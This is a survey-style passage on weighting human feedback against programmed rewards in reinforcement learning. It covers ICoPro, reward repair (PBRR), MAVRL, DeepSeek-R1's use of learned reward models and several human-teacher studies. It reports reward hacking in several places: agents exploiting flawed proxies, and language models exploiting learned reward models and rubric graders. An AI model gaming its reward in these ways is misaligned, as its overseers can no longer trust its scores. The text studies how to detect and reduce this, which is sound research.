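### Which extra information helps

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state. Everitt and colleagues imagine a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and reports the maximum reward. All the robot's readings of the shower come from the broken sensor, so nothing contradicts them. If the robot could ask somebody in the kitchen how valuable it is to stand in the shower, it could discover the fault.

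They call this decoupled feedback and prove that it lets an agent learn the true reward under either of two conditions. The first is that the agent can learn about each state from at least one place where the designer has ruled out corruption. The second is that at most q places are corrupt and the agent can learn about each state from more than 2q places. With q = 1, three places are enough, because at least two of the three reports are correct and so the majority is right.

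Careful human evaluations can meet the first condition if the agent receives them in a safe place, such as the laboratory. Watching a person act is less reliable because each action reveals something only about states the agent can soon reach from there. Live "right" and "wrong" labels probably have the same weakness, since they concern the action the agent has just taken. This is a reason to record the agent's behaviour and have the teacher judge it later.

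The theorem covers faults that depend on where the agent is when it asks, but not a teacher who overrates the shower wherever the agent is, because a majority vote would only confirm the mistake. Everitt and colleagues suggest that learning from irrational or mistaken people requires different assumptions. The methods below make such assumptions and differ mainly in how reliable they assume the teacher is.

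### Corrective actions and a proxy reward

In *Reinforcement Learning From Imperfect Corrective Actions And Proxy Rewards*, Jiang, Feng and colleagues (2024) assume that the teacher's corrections and the reward function are both flawed, but usually in different situations, so each can compensate for the other's errors. Their agent shows the teacher short recordings of its behaviour. The teacher can pick a moment and give the action the agent should have taken, or give no correction if the behaviour was good. A corrective action comes after the agent has acted, like feedback, but it names a specific action, like advice.

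The method, called ICoPro, is based on Rainbow, an improved version of the deep Q-network. It repeats three phases:

1. The agent acts, stores what happened, and collects corrections on a sample of its recordings.
2. It trains its Q-values on all the corrections so far, until they select the teacher's action in a set share of the corrected states.
3. It learns from the proxy reward while continuing to train on the corrections, which spreads their effect to earlier states.

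The training on corrections uses a margin loss:

loss = max [Q(s, a) + l(a)] − Q(s, a_T)

Here a_T is the teacher's action, the maximum runs over all actions a, and l(a) is zero for the teacher's action and a fixed margin for every other action. If the margin is 1 and the Q-values are 4 for the teacher's action and 5 for the best alternative, the loss is (5 + 1) − 4 = 2. The loss falls to zero once the Q-value of the teacher's action is at least 1 higher than that of any other action.

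In the third phase, the agent also applies this loss in states without corrections, using the action an older copy of its network would choose as the label. These pseudo-labels require no extra work from the teacher and stop the policy from changing too abruptly.

Knox and Stone found that feedback worked best when it did not change the Q-values. ICoPro uses feedback to change them, because Q-values learned only from a wrong reward function would stay wrong however long the agent trained.

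Jiang and colleagues tested ICoPro in a motorway driving simulator with several proxy rewards. One consisted only of a one-point penalty for a crash. Another, before rescaling, gave twice as many points for high speed as it subtracted for a crash. A simulated teacher, trained on a more detailed reward function, gave 1,500 corrections. ICoPro quickly came close to the teacher's driving with the various proxy rewards, while Rainbow without a teacher was unstable and often settled on a poor policy.

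They also used seven harder Atari games, with corrections on at most 1 per cent of the steps. The table shows average scores for the larger of two correction budgets. The two methods that use both signals are ICoPro and an adapted DQfD, which lacks the second phase and the pseudo-labels.

| Game | Teacher | Reward only (Rainbow) | Corrections only (HG-DAgger) | Both (DQfD) | Both (ICoPro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
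| Seaquest | 1,072 | 707 | 790 | 1,155 | 1,275 |
| Boxing | 66 | 2 | 25 | 42 | 62 |
| Battlezone | 24,485 | 17,058 | 16,573 | 18,445 | 20,030 |
| Frostbite | 5,648 | 2,766 | 3,207 | 4,176 | 4,818 |
| Alien | 2,909 | 1,320 | 2,067 | 2,080 | 2,360 |
| Hero | 26,866 | 19,414 | 13,259 | 17,814 | 23,344 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 3,540 | 1,774 | 3,052 | 2,734 | 3,188 |

ICoPro beat both single-signal methods in every game. PVP, which also combined the signals, did much worse. It pushes the Q-value of every corrected action towards 1 and that of every rejected action towards −1, regardless of the scale of the rewards.

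The Atari results are weaker evidence about wrong reward functions than they look. The proxy reward recorded only whether the score went up or down, and the simulated teacher had learned from the same signal, so the results mainly show that corrections speed up learning. The motorway results are more relevant because the teacher had learned from a different reward function.

A small study in which real people gave 500 corrections in each of two tasks also supports the method. On the motorway, with the proxy that penalized only crashes, the ICoPro agent learned to overtake at high speed, which Rainbow never learned from that proxy. ICoPro crashed in 22 per cent of episodes, compared with 41 per cent for an agent that only imitated the corrections. In Pong, ICoPro scored 7.8 and the imitating agent scored −11.3.

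### Repairing the reward function

Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, use the teacher to correct the reward function itself. Reward hacking means getting a high reward in a way the designer didn't want, as the boat did. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair (PBRR), keeps the proxy and learns a correction g for each step:

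repaired reward = proxy reward + g(s, a, s′)

The method also needs a reference policy for comparison, such as an existing policy or one that imitates a few human examples. It repeats these steps:

1. Train a policy on the current repaired reward.
2. Record episodes from this policy and from the reference policy, and ask the teacher which episode in each pair is better.
3. Fit g to all the answers collected so far.

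The third step minimizes a loss with three terms. The first term makes the teacher's answers more probable, using the same kind of preference formula as Hosseini and colleagues. The second keeps g near zero on both episodes when the proxy ranks the pair as the teacher does. When the proxy ranks the pair wrongly, the third term keeps g near zero only on the episode the teacher preferred.

Suppose the boat's proxy gives circling 120 points and finishing 100, but the teacher prefers finishing. Raising finishing to 122 or lowering circling to 98 would fit that preference equally well. PBRR favours lowering the reward for circling, because Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues think most reward hacking comes from proxies that over-reward some behaviour. The last two terms lose weight over time, so PBRR can still learn other kinds of correction if that assumption is wrong. Without these terms, the method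 performed worse and less steadily, because it raised the reward for the reference policy's mediocre actions.

The experiments used four simulated tasks with known flaws in the proxy:

| Task | Flaw in the proxy | What the agent does |
|---|---|---|
| Pandemic rules | Ignores the political cost of lockdowns | Keeps strict rules when few people are infected |
| Insulin dosing | Puts the cost of treatment first | Sacrifices the patient's health to save money |
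| Motorway traffic | Rewards average speed | Blocks the on-ramp so that other cars can't merge |
| Watering tomatoes | Counts dry tomatoes as watered when the agent is at the sprinkler | Goes to the sprinkler and never waters them all |

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues compared PBRR with five other methods, including learning a reward function from preferences alone, learning a correction with the ordinary preference loss, and training on the proxy while staying close to the reference policy. They averaged each method's score over three runs, on a scale where the reference policy scores 0 and an agent trained on the true reward scores 1.

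After two rounds of corrections, PBRR performed much better than every other method on three tasks and matched learning from preferences alone on the traffic task. By the end, it matched or beat every other method on all four tasks, and it always did better than its reference policy. It also worked with a random reference policy.

PBRR was also steadier on three of the tasks, where other methods sometimes got worse as they received more preferences. This matters because a designer without the true reward function can't easily tell which round produced the best policy.

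On the insulin task, training for much longer on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse, which suggests that the reward still had flaws the policy could exploit. The theoretical guarantee is also modest, especially when the reference policy is poor. If the teacher's preferences are free of noise and reflect how far each episode falls short of optimal behaviour, then once the policy stops changing it is at least as good as the reference policy.

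### Who wins a disagreement

If the teacher and the reward function keep disagreeing, PBRR keeps adjusting its correction until the repaired reward agrees with the teacher's preferences. It does not test whether those preferences are right. The simulated teachers in the experiments made random mistakes, mostly when comparing episodes of similar quality. If a teacher consistently preferred the worse of two behaviours, PBRR would build that preference into the reward.

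In ICoPro, Jiang and colleagues give equal weight to the loss from the proxy reward and the loss from the teacher's corrections, and note that a designer could change this if one source seems worse. Even with equal weights, one source can have more influence than the other. Suppose the proxy reward gives target Q-values of 120 for circling and 100 for heading to the finish, and the teacher corrects the agent towards the finish. If those targets stay fixed and a squared-error loss counts as much as the margin loss, training settles at 119.5 and 100.5. The correction narrows the 20-point gap by only one point, so the boat keeps circling. If the gap had been half a point, the same correction would have made the boat head to the finish.

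Corrections have more influence in the actual experiments. Jiang and colleagues train on equal numbers of corrected and ordinary steps, although corrected steps are rare, and they use rewards between −1 and 1. A designer with larger rewards would have to rescale them or increase the weight on corrections, the same problem of scale that affects Sridharan's formula.

ICoPro therefore seems the better choice when the teacher may be poor, and PBRR when the teacher can reliably recognize a good result. Jiang and colleagues showed that ICoPro could do much better than teachers who gave random corrections half the time, but they have no theory of when the proxy's errors and the teacher's errors differ enough for the method to work. If both favour the same bad action, neither loss corrects it.

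The methods also differ in what they require of the teacher. To give a corrective action, the teacher must know a better move. PBRR only requires the teacher to compare whole episodes, but an episode in the insulin task has 5,760 steps, and a person would find it hard to compare two of that length without a good summary.

### Replacing weights with likelihoods

A designer who collects several kinds of feedback has to combine them too. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, do this without setting a weight for each kind. They treat the true reward function as unknown and each piece of feedback as evidence about it. For every kind of feedback they specify a likelihood, which is the probability of that feedback if a given reward function were the true one. Bayes' rule then combines them:

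P(reward | feedback) ∝ P(reward) × P(preferences | reward) × P(demonstrations | reward) × P(ratings | reward) × P(stops | reward)

Suppose the boat's designer considers two reward functions equally likely. One scores finishing 2 points above circling, and the other scores it 2 points below. The teacher prefers finishing. The likelihood for preferences includes a parameter β for how consistently the teacher follows the true reward. At β = 1, the teacher's answer multiplies the odds of the first reward function by e², or about 7.4. At β = 0.5 it multiplies them by about 2.7, and at β = 0 it has no effect.

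The weight has therefore become an assumption about the teacher. β plays much the same role as C in Advise, and the other kinds of feedback have similar parameters. For demonstrations, one parameter describes how close to optimal the demonstrator is. For ratings, a set of cutpoints determines how good an episode must be to earn each score. For stops, where a person interrupts the agent, one parameter describes how quickly the person loses patience with bad actions, and another describes how quickly they forget earlier ones.

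These numbers are easier to justify than arbitrary weights because a designer can estimate them by studying people. Baur and colleagues also suggest learning them from the feedback. But the formula multiplies the likelihoods, which assumes that the kinds of feedback are independent once the true reward is known. If one person gives all four kinds and misunderstands the task, the agent counts a single mistake as four pieces of evidence.

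Exact calculation is impractical for large problems, so MAVRL trains a neural network to estimate the reward for each state and action, and the uncertainty of each estimate. The designer still has to tune two general training settings. Baur and colleagues tested MAVRL on three grid worlds and three standard control tasks, scaling the results so that a random policy scored 0 and one trained on the true reward scored about 100. With all four kinds of feedback, MAVRL scored between 93.5 and 100. Averaging separately trained reward models scored between 47 and 94 on the grid worlds and 60 on a spacecraft-landing task.

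The combination included more feedback than any single kind. When Baur and colleagues held the total amount of feedback constant, combinations still matched or beat the best single kind on the control tasks, but a single informative kind was often better on the grids.

In the test most useful to a designer, one kind of feedback was noisier or harsher than the model assumed. On two of the grids, models that used only the affected kind kept between 10 and 79 per cent of their original score. MAVRL, which used all four kinds, kept at least 90 per cent when the affected kind was preferences, ratings or stops. When the demonstrator was less reliable than assumed, it kept only 38 per cent on one grid and 50 per cent on the other, because it treated the demonstrations as such strong evidence that the other feedback couldn't outweigh them.

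All the feedback in these tests was simulated. MAVRL also has no programmed reward function, though a designer could add one as further evidence. That would require a likelihood model of how the programmed reward differs from what the designer wants, and Everitt and colleagues showed that this kind of assumption is unavoidable.

### Limiting a learned reward in DeepSeek-R1

Developers of language models face the same choice between reliable but narrow rules and broader learned judgements. DeepSeek used both to train the reasoning model described in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). For mathematics, programming and logic, programmed rules checked the answers, for example by running code on test cases. For general questions, such as writing requests, learned reward models scored helpfulness and safety.

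The teacher for helpfulness was another language model. DeepSeek had its earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, compare each pair of answers four times in randomized order, and kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. A reward model then learned to predict these preferences, so any consistent bias in DeepSeek-V3 could pass into the reward.

DeepSeek added the preference rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in the second stage of reinforcement learning. It reports that longer training on them may lead to reward hacking. In one of its training runs, the score from the helpfulness model kept rising while the language model's results on Codeforces, a programming competition site, got worse. DeepSeek also did not use learned reward models for reasoning tasks, because it had found that models learn to exploit them in large-scale training.

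DeepSeek also changes how much it trusts each signal over time, but in the opposite direction from Knox and Stone, whose schedule fades out the teacher's influence. It starts with the reliable rules and adds the learned preferences at the end, when there is little time left to exploit them. It also applies the rules and the preference model to different types of question, so they rarely score the same answer. The 400 steps are a practical limit for one training run, and a designer of another system would have to find a different one.

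According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), rules and test cases still suit tasks with answers that are easy to check, but DeepSeek has since stopped training reward models that output a single score for other tasks. The language model now judges answers to those tasks itself using rubrics, and reinforcement learning improves both its judging and its answering. DeepSeek also replaced the stage that mixed different rewards, and now trains separate specialists and has the final model learn from them.

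DeepSeek describes the new scoring as highly robust and says it needs few human labels. But a model that grades its own answers is likely to repeat the same mistakes in its grading. Matching a teacher against similar policies has the same weakness. Rubrics can also be wrong or incomplete. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) proposes a way to reduce reward hacking in rubric-based training, which usually scores each criterion separately and adds up the results. Its experiments use one language model to grade answers during training and a different one to evaluate the finished system, so an agent that has learned to exploit the first judge doesn't automatically get a good result from the second.

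## Testing with simulated and human teachers

A thorough test of a weighting method needs more teaching than people can supply. Suppose a designer tries four values of the feedback likelihood L, five values of the consistency C and two patterns of error, with 30 runs of each combination. At ten minutes of teaching per run, these 1,200 runs would take 200 hours for one method on one task. For this reason, *CueLearner* (2025), a method for teaching robots, uses simulated teachers in every experiment except a final one on a real robot. Simulated teachers are a sensible place to start, but people differ from them in ways that affect the trust weight.

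### Setting up the comparison

A test needs at least two baselines, an agent that learns from reward alone, to check whether the teacher helps, and one that learns from feedback alone, such as a TAMER agent, to check whether the reward function helps. If a method beats the reward-only agent but only matches the feedback-only one, the designer hasn't shown that combining the signals justifies the extra work.

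The reward-only agent should also be as strong as possible. *Quantifying the Effect of Feedback Frequency in Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Harnack, Pivin-Bachler and Navarro-Guerrero, 2022) tunes the learning settings for an agent without a teacher and keeps them for every amount of feedback. The trust weight can't be tuned this way because it has no effect without a teacher. The designer can choose it using one group of simulated teachers and then test it, unchanged, on a different group. If the designer instead tunes the weight for each teacher, or gives the agent the true C as Griffith and colleagues did, the results show only how well the method works when the teacher's quality is already known.

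Each value of C needs to be tested with two simulated teachers. At C = 0.8, the first gives the wrong label at random one time in five. The second is always wrong in a group of neighbouring states that make up a fifth of the agent's visits, and always right elsewhere. Both have the same average accuracy, but repeated labels for the same state can correct only the random errors.

People's errors cluster. In the Mountain Car study by Bignold and colleagues, people's advice was least accurate in the middle of the range of states, where the best action switches direction. They probably knew the right answer but responded too late. Late advice does no harm if the next state has the same best action, but late feedback often applies to a different action from the one the teacher meant.

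### Two ways to score a learning curve

The area under the learning curve is the total score over all of training, so learning quickly raises it. Final performance is the score at the end of training. Suppose agent A scores 60 in every episode, while agent B scores 1 in the first episode, improves by 1 point per episode until it reaches 100, and then stays there.

| Measure | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
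| Area after 100 episodes | 6,000 | 5,050 |
| Score in episode 100 | 60 | 100 |
| Area after 200 episodes | 12,000 | 15,050 |

After 100 episodes, A has the larger area and B has the better final score. After 200 episodes, B leads on both, so the ranking by area depends on how long the designer chooses to train. The area matters more if every attempt is expensive, as on a robot, while final performance matters more if the agent trains in a simulator and people use only the finished policy. Q-learning always found an optimal policy on Cederborg and colleagues' Pac-Man boards, so the final scores would not have differed. They instead used the average score over 1,000 games, which is equivalent to the area.

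The learning curves of agents with and without a teacher can cross in either direction. Harnack and colleagues trained simulated robot arms to reach targets, with a teacher that objected whenever a move took the hand further from the target. The arm then undid the move and tried another. On an arm with four joints, agents that the teacher checked at 99 per cent of steps failed about 50 percentage points less often than unaided agents early in training, but their best result was 3 points worse. With seven joints, the same amount of checking made agents fail up to 81 points more often during training, but their best result was 2 points better.

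The arms had no teacher during the evaluations. A teacher who undoes every mistake makes training easier, but the arm gets little practice at recovering from bad positions. On another arm, Harnack and colleagues started with no teacher, introduced one at half the steps after 14 rounds of training, and raised this to 99 per cent of steps four rounds later. The arm learned quickly early on and did well later, although this schedule reverses the usual one, in which the teacher's influence fades.

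### Consistency, frequency and obedience

*Improving interactive reinforcement learning* (Cruz, Magg and colleagues, 2019) varied L, C and a third number, obedience, which is the probability that the learner follows the teacher's advice. A simulated robot had to wipe a table, moving a cup out of the way. The task had 53 states and seven actions. The robot earned 1 point for finishing and lost 1 for an irreversible mistake and 0.01 for any other step. The teacher was another agent that had already learned the task. It gave advice rather than feedback, so C was the share of suggestions that were right. Obedience is a fixed trust weight, much like p in control sharing.

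Each condition had 100 learners. With C = 1, learners did much better than those without a teacher, even if they followed only a quarter of the suggestions. With C = 0.75, they did no better than learners without a teacher, and more frequent advice slightly lowered their reward. When the teacher gave advice a quarter of the time, raising C from 0.8 to 0.95 took learners from roughly the unaided level to nearly the level of those with a perfect teacher. Increasing the frequency of advice made little difference by comparison.

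A calculation shows why a few errors matter so much here. Suppose a task takes twenty steps, and a learner that always follows advice has a one-in-four chance of receiving it at each step. If C is 0.75, the learner follows at least one wrong suggestion in 72 per cent of attempts. If C is 0.95, this falls to 22 per cent. In the cleaning task, one wrong action could end the attempt, so these results probably exaggerate the harm that bad advice does in tasks where mistakes are less serious. Harnack and colleagues' results show that the frequency of feedback can matter a great deal even when the teacher follows the same rule.

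The best level of obedience depended on the teacher. Learners that followed a quarter of the suggestions did best with a poor teacher, while those that followed all of them did best with a consistent teacher.

Cruz and colleagues also found that the best performer was not the best teacher. One candidate teacher had collected 333 points during training by nearly always taking the shorter of two routes, but it had never visited some states. Another had explored both routes evenly and finished with −13 points. Learners taught by the second candidate learned faster and collected more reward because it could give good advice in more situations. A designer who picks a simulated teacher by its score may therefore get one whose errors are concentrated in the states where a learner most needs help.

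### What silence means

In Cederborg and colleagues' study, 26 people played Pac-Man for five minutes and then judged recorded games by pressing one key for "correct action" and another for "bad action". For the last two videos, the experimenters told half of them that Pac-Man would take silence to mean it had made no mistake, and the other half that it would take silence to mean it could have done better. These videos were mirror images of two that the participants had already judged, so each person labelled equivalent moves under the original and the new instructions without noticing the repetition.

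The table shows the average score per game of agents that learned from reward and from these labels.

| Source of the labels | Board 2 | Board 3 |
|---|---|---|
| No teacher | 426 | 354 |
| Simulated expert | 444 | 372 |
| People, no instructions about silence | 462 | 413 |
| People told that silence means "good" | 447 | 371 |
| People told that silence means "bad" | 459 | 410 |

Telling people that silence meant "good" made their labels less useful, and on board 3 it removed their whole advantage over the simulated expert. The agent still did best when it counted silence as "right", which worked better than counting it as "wrong" even with labels from people who had been told that silence meant "bad".

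This may have more to do with the videos than with people. The experimenters had played the recorded games themselves, so most of the moves were reasonable. When Cederborg and colleagues labelled every recorded move "right", without consulting any teacher, the agent did better than when they labelled every move "wrong". With a beginner's moves, counting silence as approval could easily do harm. The participants also never saw an agent respond to their labels, so the study couldn't show how teachers change their feedback as a learner improves.

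Participants in Bignold and colleagues' Mountain Car study also showed the usual bias towards praise. Of their feedback, 66 per cent was positive, and one person gave only praise. Advise can't describe a generous teacher with a single C, because it gives both labels the same weight. Suppose a teacher says "right" to 90 per cent of good actions and 50 per cent of bad ones. A "right" then multiplies the odds that an action is good by 0.9 / 0.5 = 1.8, while a "wrong" divides them by 0.5 / 0.1 = 5. Advise would therefore rely too heavily on this teacher's praise or too little on their criticism.

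### Feedback that depends on the learner

In *Interactive Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback*, MacGlashan, Ho and colleagues (2017) tested whether people judge an action on its own or against what the learner usually does. They recruited workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to train a virtual dog to reach a yellow square as fast as possible without crossing a green area. The workers rated each step on a scale from −50 (a mild electric shock) to +50 (praise and treats).

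MacGlashan and colleagues fixed the dog's behaviour in advance. In the first two episodes, it walked straight through the green area, took a safe detour, or took the shortest safe route, depending on the group. In the third episode, the dog took the detour in every group. The researchers compared the ratings for the first step of that episode, which was identical for everyone.

| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median rating |
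|---|---|---|
| Crossed the green area | +9.8 | +24 |
| Took the detour | −18.3 | −23.5 |
| Took the shortest safe route | −10.8 | −18 |

People praised the step when it was an improvement and criticized it otherwise. The first group's ratings differed significantly from those of the other two groups.

A fixed C can't represent this change in feedback, or the similar change when trainers teach the rat in stages to pull a chain. The detour is never optimal, so C for that step is 0 while the teacher praises it and 1 once the teacher criticizes it. If both periods have equally many labels, C averages 0.5, the same as for a teacher who guesses. Estimating C separately for each state wouldn't help, since the state is the same throughout. The agent would have to re-estimate C as its policy changes, or interpret the feedback differently.

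MacGlashan and colleagues chose a different interpretation. Their algorithm, COACH (Convergent Actor-Critic by Humans), treats feedback as an estimate of the advantage, which is how much better an action is than the agent's current policy:

A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s)

V(s) is the return the agent can expect from state s if it behaves as usual. Suppose crossing the green area is worth 20 points, the detour 60 and the shortest safe route 80. For a dog that always crosses the green area, the detour has an advantage of 60 − 20 = +40. For a dog that always takes the shortest route, it has an advantage of 60 − 80 = −20. Once a dog always takes the detour, its advantage is zero, which fits the observation that people praise an action less as the learner adopts it. (The workers were harsher than this, since they gave the repeated detour a negative rating.)

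COACH uses feedback to change the probabilities of actions directly. Praise makes recent actions more likely, criticism makes them less likely, and silence has no effect. One of the researchers used it to train a wheeled robot in five behaviours, such as following a ball, in less than two minutes each. TAMER learned only the three simplest. It tended to forget what it had learned because it treats each piece of feedback as a value to predict. After strong praise for staying still, a single mild "right" lowered the predicted value of staying still below that of moving forward, so the robot moved. Under COACH, even mild praise would have made staying still more likely.

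The robot had no programmed reward function, so the experiment doesn't show how to weigh feedback against reward. But it suggests a better simulated teacher, one that says "right" when an action is better than the agent's current behaviour and "wrong" when it is worse. If a weighting method works with fixed labels but fails with this teacher, it will probably have trouble with human teachers too.

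### Measuring the teacher's experience

Human teachers can also give up. In *Newtonian Action Advice*, Krening and Feigh (2019) had 24 people aged 18 to 62 train two agents to rescue an injured person from a radiation leak in a grid world. One agent used policy shaping and learned from spoken praise and criticism. The other used Newtonian Action Advice. The teacher says "up", "down", "left" or "right", and the agent keeps moving that way for a set number of steps. The agent stores the advice for each state it passes through and follows it whenever it returns, until the teacher says something else. Both agents used Bayesian Q-learning wherever they had no instructions.

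After each session, the participants rated the agent from 0 to 10. They found the advice-taking agent significantly less frustrating (p = 0.005), and also more intelligent, more responsive and easier to understand. It collected more reward in less training time, although the participants gave both agents about the same number of instructions.

The comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the trust weight. The advice carried more information than praise or criticism. The policy-shaping agent also relied on software trained on film reviews to determine whether a comment was positive, while the other agent had to recognize only four words.

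The participants' explanations are more useful to a designer. Their frustration depended on whether they felt powerless, whether they could understand the agent's choices, how complicated the instructions were, and whether the agent acted on them immediately. The participants didn't mention reward or training time. Krening and Feigh also report that agents that follow advice only some of the time are more frustrating, because they seem to ignore the teacher. A low trust weight can therefore lead a human teacher to give less feedback, whereas a simulated teacher would keep giving it however little the agent used it.

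Krening and Feigh gave advice complete priority over the Q-values, so the agent can never unlearn bad advice by itself. They accept this because they want to let people choose how the agent does the task. In one test, the simulated teacher's route kept away from the radiation and scored 100, while the shortest route scored 102. Giving up two points for safety is reasonable, but the same rule would also preserve a misunderstanding that lost many more points.

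Krening and Feigh's simulations show how a simulated teacher can mislead a designer. When the agent followed each piece of advice for five steps instead of one, it did better at first but later learned a worse policy. It had extended some advice to squares next to a wall and kept walking into the wall. The simulated teacher, which responded at random 20 per cent of the time, took many episodes to correct this, whereas a person would have stepped in at once. Krening and Feigh say they might have rejected the longer setting if they had relied on this result.

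Questionnaires add little work to a study. *Reward Learning through Ranking Mean Squared Error* (2026) had people rate video clips for a method that learns from ratings alone, and ended each one-hour session with the NASA TLX, a standard survey of mental workload.

### Recent studies with people and a reward function

According to *GUIDE* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2024), most human studies of real-time feedback have had fewer than ten participants, often including the designers. The researchers recruited 50 adults who knew nothing about the algorithms or the tasks. Each person trained agents on bowling, a treasure hunt in a maze and hide-and-seek, and rated them continuously by moving a mouse over a scale. The agent added each rating to the programmed reward. A model learned to predict the ratings so that it could replace the person after about ten minutes. The baselines included agents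 trained with reward alone, with feedback alone, and with a detailed reward function written by experts. GUIDE raised the success rate by up to 30 per cent over the reward-only agent.

Adding feedback to reward did well here, although it did worst among Knox and Stone's four finalists. The tasks may explain the difference. In the maze games, the agent earned 10 points for success and lost 1 for every step, so ratings at every step gave it information that the reward function didn't.

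Ji and Chen (2025), in *Pref-GUIDE*, reanalysed the same 50 people's ratings and found that a person often rated nearly identical behaviour very differently at different times. They suspect that people reward exploration early on and later expect results, which would fit the virtual-dog study. Their method therefore compares ratings only within windows of ten ratings, or about five seconds. Each window gives 45 pairs, and pairs whose ratings differ by less than 5 per cent of the scale count as ties. A reward model learns from these comparisons and guides the agent once the person has left.

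With feedback from the 15 people who had scored best on cognitive tests, the first version beat GUIDE on all three tasks. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse than GUIDE on the treasure hunt, a weakness that testing with only the top 15 would have missed. A second version, which decided each pair by a vote among the 50 people's models, did best with both groups and beat the expert-written reward function in the two maze games.

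*Integrating Human Feedback into a Reinforcement Learning-Based Framework for Adaptive User Interfaces* (2025) applies the same general idea to software that adjusts its layout. Each participant's agent learned from a model of user engagement based on data from 25 other people, and from a correction trained on that participant's feedback. Participants gave 8,356 responses in total.

### Signs of a badly set trust weight

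Loops are the easiest sign to spot, because the agent's predicted feedback rises while its score falls. To find the cause, the designer can copy the agent and set the teacher's weight to zero in the copy. If the copy leaves the loop, the weight was too high. If it stays, the problem is in the Q-values, because either earlier approval has distorted them or the reward function favours the loop.

Early gains followed by a plateau suggest that the teacher's influence has lasted too long. The taught agent quickly reaches the teacher's standard but can't get past it, while the reward-only agent overtakes the taught one. A designer can check this by copying the agent halfway through training and lowering the weight on feedback in the copy. A plateau can also have other causes. On one of Cederborg and colleagues' boards, progress stalled because some agents learned to grab the central pellet too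 early, which let the ghost trap them. Some agents didn't settle on a good policy until about the 750th game.

If an agent trained with teacher feedback does no better than one trained on reward alone, the weight on the feedback may be too low. Dagenais and David (2025) show this in *Complex Model Transformations by Reinforcement Learning with Uncertain Human Guidance*, using a 12-by-12 frozen lake where an agent has to reach a goal without falling into holes. Before training, an adviser rates some of the squares and attaches an uncertainty u to the ratings. By the paper's formulas, the strongest warning about a hole cuts an untrained agent's probability of stepping into it from 25 per cent to zero if u is 0, but only to about 22 per cent if u is 0.8.

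One of the two researchers gave advice on a tenth of the squares. The table shows how often the agent reached the goal in 10,000 episodes, averaged over 30 runs.

| Uncertainty u | Times the agent reached the goal |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9,768 |
| 0.2 | 8,538 |
| 0.4 | 6,121 |
| 0.6 | 3,489 |
| 0.8 | 1,126 |
| No advice | 698 |

At u = 0.6 and above, the improvement over no advice was not statistically significant. The adviser knew the whole map in every condition, and the experimenters set u artificially. The agent therefore lost most of the benefit by giving good advice too little weight.

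A poor teacher can produce the same flat result, as in the cleaning task at C = 0.75. To tell the two causes apart, the designer can keep the weight fixed and substitute a simulated teacher who is always right. If the agent still does no better than with reward alone, the weight is too low or the feedback values are too small relative to the reward. If the agent improves sharply, the weight is high enough for it to benefit from good feedback, and the original teacher's labels are the more likely problem.
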